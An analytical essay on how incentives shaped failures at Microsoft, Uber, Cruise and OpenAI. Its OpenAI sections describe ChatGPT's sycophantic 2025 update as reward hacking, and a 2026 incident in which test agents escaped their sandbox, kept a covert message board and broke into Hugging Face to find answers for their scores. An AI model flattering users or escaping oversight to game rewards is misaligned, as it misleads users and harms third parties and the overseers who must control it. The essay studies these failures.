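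One third of one part of a bonus may be a weak incentive. For the year that ended in June 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to about $79 million, most of it in shares. A serious breach could lower the share price, but so could a late product. The multitask problem could arise here too, depending on what the company counts as security progress. The employee reviews affect many more people, including those who decide whether to postpone a tedious job such as automating key replacement.

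The evidence of any effect is mixed. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it had begun storing its signing keys in protected hardware and replacing them automatically, which directly addresses one cause of the breach. But the company had started its wider security programme in November 2023, before it changed anyone's pay. Joyce (2024), who had been a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* in April 2024 that he had already seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations.

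In July 2025, hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update had not fully fixed. One incident can't show that the bonuses failed, since there might have been more incidents without them. A better test would compare how quickly teams fixed known security problems before and after their managers' pay changed.

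### The Board's limits and its end

The Board could not compel anyone to provide documents or testimony. It reported that Microsoft cooperated fully, but the company declined to explain how it was deciding whether to correct its inaccurate post, because this would reveal privileged legal advice. Voluntary cooperation may be enough to establish how a token works, but it is less likely to produce an email in which an executive puts a sale ahead of a repair. Many of the report's footnotes also cite only an anonymised source, so readers can't check the evidence.

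Some of the Board's twelve members had ties to organisations involved in the case. None worked for Microsoft or the three rivals described in the report, but the deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and briefed the Board. Eight members represented the federal government, which was a victim and a major Microsoft customer. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped respond to the breach, and each had an official on the Board. The Board criticised federal security requirements for cloud services, but wrote little about why agencies had bought email without the logs they would need. These ties are a reason to check what the Board left out, though they don't make its findings about Microsoft wrong, especially as the company accepted them.

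In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks. It had recommended that the cybersecurity agency check every year which protections each major cloud provider was using and publish the results. After the dismissals, the Board could no longer follow up on that recommendation or on its advice to Microsoft.

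## Uber's test car in Tempe: crash investigators examine an automated system

The NTSB can demand evidence, unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, which depended on companies to cooperate. In March 2018 the NTSB began investigating the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to a fraction of a second and criticises how Uber managed its testing, but contains much less about why Uber's managers made those choices.

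### Six seconds

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo towards her at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
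| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changed to a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
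| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object and predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators regularly encountered people doing so.

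Uber built in the delay deliberately because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second in case the hazard disappeared or the operator took over. It didn't warn the operator that the wait had begun. If braking within Uber's limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the car slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

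Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the permitted maximum, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. Both companies said the systems were incompatible because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested the same model of car with a dummy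 on a closed course and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's system on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which braking command would take priority. The incompatibility was real, but engineers solved it within nine months of the crash. The NTSB doesn't report whether anyone had considered these changes earlier, or what effect the wait would have had.

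Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one operator. It told the NTSB that this change allowed it to increase the number of test cars.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the car later hit Herzberg. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew before the crash that some operators used their phones.

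### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB put the operator first and the company's safety management second:

1. **Probable cause:** the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. **Contributing factors at Uber's self-driving unit:** inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
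3. **Further contributing factors:** Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB did not list the software's mistakes as a separate cause. It expected a system under development to fail, and focused on who or what should have caught the failure. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post, similarly puts the primary fault in the arrangements for the safety driver.

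There is a good case for listing the operator first among the causes. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. She also told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the records contradict this.

But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and the 18 violations suggest that another operator might have done the same. Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the death or made it less likely, so the death did not depend on her inattention alone.

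Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between the operator and the company. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The NTSB does not determine liability, so its ranking of causes can't justify this difference. It is much easier to prove that one person was watching a television show than that several managers committed a crime by changing how they staffed the cars.

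### What the NTSB did not pursue

The NTSB's definition of safety culture covers values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies but omits rewards, which its report seldom considers. For example, Uber's head of operations was also the unit's safety manager, and the NTSB objected to a lack of experience in safety management. But a more experienced person would still have had to judge the risks of tests they were responsible for keeping going. After the crash, Uber addressed that conflict directly by creating a separate safety department.

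The report also describes two incentives for operators without discussing their effects. Uber gave awards for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the operator had received one for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of her driving before the crash. Uber also encouraged operators to report their own violations, but few people would report using a phone when they could be fired for it.

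Journalists examined the influence of Uber's senior management. According to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi had considered closing the self-driving unit, and the Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Business Insider, citing employees and documents it had viewed, reported that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress him on a ride planned for about April. In another Business Insider investigation, summarised by a reader in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, engineers were reportedly under pressure to make the ride smoother for a year-end demonstration.

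If these accounts are accurate, the planned ride meets three of the tests for an incentive explanation: it was on record before the crash, it bore on a particular decision, and the people involved knew about it. But Uber's worry about false alarms is a plausible alternative. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed sudden braking, but braking for no reason is dangerous. Delaying the brakes could make the ride smoother and rear-end collisions less likely, so the delay alone can't show which purpose mattered. Dated versions of the software might help to show this. Business Insider's explanation would be much stronger if engineers introduced or lengthened the delay after Uber planned the ride, without any increase in false alarms.

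Pressure to log miles is less well documented. The New York Times obtained 100 pages of company documents and reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention, as quoted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. The target concerned how rarely operators took over, not how far the cars drove. It could still be dangerous, because an operator who hesitates to take over improves the figure. The NTSB mentions a similar criticism of California's rule that companies must report such interventions, but doesn't examine Uber's target.

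The best evidence of production pressure is Uber's own statement that removing the second operator allowed it to run more cars. Uber gave this explanation after the crash, but a company has little reason to invent one that makes it look worse. Days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed the unit's leaders about "poor behavior" by operators and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Investigators could have tested Uber's explanation further by checking whether phone violations became more common after the change, but the NTSB gives only the total number of violations.

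The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system, and asked federal and state authorities to review companies' safety plans. None of its recommendations concerned targets or rewards. At the time of the NTSB's report, Arizona still allowed other companies to test as Uber had. Uber resumed testing with two operators, a 25 mph (40 km/h) limit and a camera that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. It expected to complete the safety system by 2024 but agreed to sell the unit in December 2020.

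### Cruise hires its own investigators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it as it pulled over. Cruise explained that its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. California suspended the company's permit on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what its staff had told regulators.

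The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, shows how much a hired investigator can see. Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access, and they reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including private messages between executives, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff intended to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, internet problems probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and the staff didn't mention the dragging.

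Quinn Emanuel attributed this to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. The messages support much of that explanation. Early news stories had wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. Executives became fixated on correcting them, and one wrote that the company was "under siege".

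The firm mentions Cruise's planned expansion, but its list of reasons leaves out what the executives stood to lose. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco and had explored starting services in several other cities, all of which depended on regulators' trust. It therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise the other driver and say little about the dragging.

Cruise excluded the safety of its cars and operations from Quinn Emanuel's review. A separate engineering consultancy examined the technical cause. Quinn Emanuel did not ask whether commercial pressure had affected when or where Cruise put driverless cars on the road. It also did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings rests mainly on Cruise's employees and records. A forensic review could not establish which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen.

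Cruise also had something to gain from the report. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) noted that Cruise had paid for it and that General Motors hoped admitting the failings would help get the cars back on the road. The managers it criticised had left by then (Fortune, 2024), so blaming them did the company little harm, although the messages suggest they deserved much of the criticism. Luu, who published a summary of the report, argues that the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies. If so, replacing a few executives might not prevent a repeat.

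The firm also concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. This conclusion had some support, since Cruise had sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator within hours of their first meeting and had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police and fire departments. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

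## OpenAI's 2025 rollback of a flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Cruise had paid a law firm to investigate its staff, but OpenAI investigated itself and published its full explanation a week after releasing the update.

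OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post on 29 April, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, called that post "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage.

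### How several small changes produced flattery

To train GPT-4o for ChatGPT, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish how it had weighted the reward signals.

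An invented example shows how changes that seem safe in separate tests can cause a failure when combined. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can write a flattering reply or an honest one. The primary signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 and the honest one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.9 and 0.5. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. The flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs signal passes about 43 percent. Two changes that each add 15 percentage points would look harmless when tested separately, because each would raise the thumbs signal only to 35 percent. Together they would raise it to 50 percent, and the flattering reply would get the higher reward.

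OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on another measure of users' approval. According to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users two responses millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred, and engineers trained the model on these choices. People who worked on the model told the Journal that some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make it unsafe. If they are right, the thumbs signal made an existing problem worse.

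### Which checks could stop the release

OpenAI's post of 2 May describes how the company reviewed an update before release. The last column matters most for incentives because a check that can't delay a release is easy to overrule.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Yes |
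| Tests for hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Not reported | Little, since OpenAI used them mainly to track progress |
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Not stated |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off | Not enough to stop this release |
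| A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users | Thumbs, preferences between responses, and usage patterns | Good | Not stated, but the good results decided this release |
| Test for sycophancy | Flattery and excessive agreement | None in the release process | None |

The decision-makers had good numbers from most of these checks, but some experienced testers had raised a vague objection. OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call.

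The testers' doubts probably seemed less important at the time than they do now. If testers had also doubted earlier updates that turned out well, overruling them again would have been easier to defend. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year but did not report how often testers' judgments had conflicted with A/B test results.

The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had written guidelines instructing the model to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own. A test was therefore feasible. An investigator would want to know who was responsible for finishing OpenAI's test and what other work took priority over it.

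The A/B tests were unlikely to fill the gap. A user can give a thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it is flattering, and both are counted the same way. A brief trial also could not show whether someone later regretted taking the advice. The training and the trial shared a weakness, so a model that had learned to please users in training was likely to get good ratings from users in the trial.

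### Return visits and competition

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. They describe a measure that OpenAI's posts do not mention by name, the rate at which users return. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI began tracking usage by the hour, day, week and month in early 2023. The tracking was controversial among researchers, who asked why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025 the daily and weekly return rate had become an important measure.

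Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and the A/B tests then helped OpenAI choose among these. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it the next day. OpenAI therefore relied on users' approval twice, first to train the candidates and then to pick one. The company may also have been able to release another finalist, rather than having to choose between HH and nothing.

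OpenAI and the employees differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The channel's dated messages would probably settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Times has published them.

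The role of return rates in the decision is less clear. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the A/B measures in its post and cited users' positive signals as a reason for the release, so return rates probably had some influence. But the employees who described HH's return rate did so anonymously, after the update had become an embarrassment. Users also preferred HH's responses directly, and OpenAI might have released HH for that reason alone.

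Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This defence is reasonable, since people tend to abandon useless products. But OpenAI had already worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Distressed people may simply use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone, but it does make a high return rate poor evidence that users are benefiting.

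The evidence that competition influenced this release is even weaker. Neither the Times nor the Journal reports that OpenAI had a deadline for the April update or was trying to beat a rival's release. The company did need billions of dollars from investors, and its success depended partly on getting more people to use and pay for ChatGPT. An investigator could learn more by finding out who approved HH and whether that person also had a growth target.

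OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly towards users' approval, and the model gained it through flattery, a form of reward hacking. The company's decision was similar, because it judged the result partly by users' approval and return visits while nobody measured the harm done by bad advice. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, measured work took priority over unmeasured work.

The comparison has limits. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, but the people approving the release could consult the uneasy testers, which GPT-4o could not, and they chose to go ahead. They also had reasons to avoid flattery, since it could damage the company's reputation, and they withdrew the update within days. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to release a flattering model. The incentive could explain why good user numbers outweighed the testers' doubts, but nobody has compared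 this release with others at OpenAI where the numbers were less favourable.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that it had restored a version with "more balanced" responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was the March update, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because GG had improved at maths, science and coding.

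OpenAI's post-mortem focused on one update, HH, which most people had for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't all be blamed on HH, and some of the conversations had started before its release. Keeping GG may have mattered more, but OpenAI did not explain in its posts what it gave up by choosing GG over an older version.

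### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as able to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good
- explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, using expert judgement as well as measurements
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline and A/B tests
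- sometimes let volunteers try an early version
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

The post of 29 April had also promised to revise how OpenAI used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

The power to block a launch comes closest to changing incentives, because a tester with a convincing objection would no longer need a number to support it. But OpenAI did not say who would hold this power, or whether that person would also be responsible for user growth. After the *Columbia* disaster, by contrast, investigators asked NASA for an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. OpenAI also did not promise to change its growth targets.

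### Less flattery, same pressure

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its replacement, the main GPT-5 model, 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

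This is a large improvement, but OpenAI made the measurements itself and called the results with real users preliminary. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests used a similar score, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the score can detect. Independent researchers would need to test for subtler flattery, such as leaving out a criticism.

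Outside researchers did find GPT-5 safer in related ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. MIT researchers found it much better in simulated crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These studies tested how the model treated people in distress and did not measure how often it flattered other users.

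It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems can now stop a launch. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, as quoted in Sakshi Post's *Families sue OpenAI over alleged suicides, psychological harm linked to ChatGPT*. That changes the release process, although failing a standard test doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week after automated monitoring found more content flags. But like the flattering ChatGPT update, this one was withdrawn only after its release.

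The same notes show that OpenAI has not consistently kept its promise to explain known limitations. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, but its entries for the February, March and May 2026 updates to ChatGPT's default models describe improvements in tone and style and no limitations. The March update reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which suggests that OpenAI was still correcting behaviour that could keep people chatting.

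The pressure to please users had also returned by then. Some people missed GPT-4o's warmth after GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competition yet, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

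In December Altman sent staff a memo about the threat from Google. The Journal article that Low reproduced quotes it as calling for "better use of user signals" to lead LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between two models' responses. GPT-4o had reached the top of that ranking after training on the same kind of preference. The memo is stronger evidence than the employees' recollections because it gives Altman's own words, though readers have only the extracts the Journal chose. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful. OpenAI may have learned to use the signal more safely, but it still wanted the higher ranking that the signal could bring.

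The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, a model due that month. Despite the resemblance to April, this is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise about blocking launches, because those employees wanted more time to improve the model and the article does not mention a safety objection.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that most users had moved on and that their feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" its successors. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites another reason from the Wall Street Journal: officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain.

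### What the lawsuits could reveal

The court filings that deal most directly with release decisions concern GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* summarises the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint also quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, saying that the company put product and revenue "above all else". IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) describes similar claims in private lawsuits, at least 18 of which have been combined in a California proceeding.

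If true, these claims would show that OpenAI put a launch date ahead of testing a year before the flattering update, but not that it did so again. Leike's email was written at the time, but it concerns the company's general priorities.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they allege the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and notes that no court has established the claims. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that no system is perfect and points to protections such as parental controls and reminders to take a break.

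Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for its records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records may provide the most useful evidence, since they could include HH's return rates, the testers' messages and the name of whoever approved the release.

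## OpenAI's agents and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had a more serious failure than the flattering ChatGPT update, this time with AI models it was still testing. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that reconstructs the models' actions in great detail but gives much less detail about the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

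### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running the models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The agents weren't supposed to have free access to the internet, but they could download software packages from a server in OpenAI's research network. They found flaws in this server that let them get online. They also left notes for one another on it, and these grew into a message board where agents working on separate tasks shared files and discoveries.

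Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They found publicly available login details for Hugging Face users and used them, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to break in between 11 and 13 July. They copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

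An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Nobody had told either model to attack Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers that would raise their scores, which makes the attack an extreme case of reward hacking.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

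| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server and used the message board | An internal team observed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the package server, after gaining administrator control of it | Responders shut the server down, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it |
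| 7 July | | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Got back online, then attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI detected the attack |
| 16 and 17 July | | After Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 and 20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders investigated an alert and found the connection to Hugging Face |

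OpenAI does not say whom the internal team told in May, or what anyone did about it. The lack of a response mattered because OpenAI was still training the research model that would attack Hugging Face in July, and the message board and the route to the internet were open during that training.

The advice on 27 June is easier to understand. ExploitGym tests hacking, so staff who traced suspicious activity back to it could reasonably have thought the test was working as intended. But the responders had also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, which the test did not require.

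By 5 July, responders knew that the agents had taken control of the server. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

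OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, which the company says were not involved in the attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, a week after the attack had ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to realise that its models were responsible.

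### Impossible tasks and rewarded probing

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour begins with the test, in which 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model across many attempts. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

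ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI looked into this during its investigation, but does not say when it first heard the claim. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published with the technical report, includes the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An investigator would want to know whether anyone had considered removing the tasks that might be impossible, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

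Training had also taught the research model to look for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, the agent's tools could not do what the instructions asked, and it earned its reward by taking control of more of its environment than it was meant to. OpenAI says that infrastructure faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved properly.

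OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning for similar behaviour and found that probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at about the same rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply. These increases support the explanation that rewards shaped the model, but do not prove it, because a more capable model would find more openings even if nobody rewarded it for looking.

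OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents, which are both useful abilities. But the longer an agent worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI concedes that it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide which ones to punish. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward depended on whether the agent had the answer, which was easy to measure, and much less on how the agent got it.

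OpenAI concludes that the attack came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The scale of the attack may well have been unexpected, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of AI agents attacked anyone without authorisation. But OpenAI intended the models to be persistent, and its staff had seen the messages in May and June.

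The word "rare" is also doubtful. According to a lawsuit that California filed in November 2026, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that many may have been trivial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified. Incidents this severe may have been rare even if losing control of an agent was not.

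### A post-mortem about the models

OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons. It said it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and that in hindsight "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The report mentions "on-call response staff" and "leaders" but does not explain what any of them were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees and was "not the full report we need".

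A blameless review normally leaves out names, but it should still include people's reasons. In Allspaw's reviews at Etsy, engineers were supposed to describe what they had expected and assumed. Readers of OpenAI's report cannot tell whether the staff on call on 27 June thought the activity was harmless, thought somebody else was dealing with it, or worried about interrupting an important test. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

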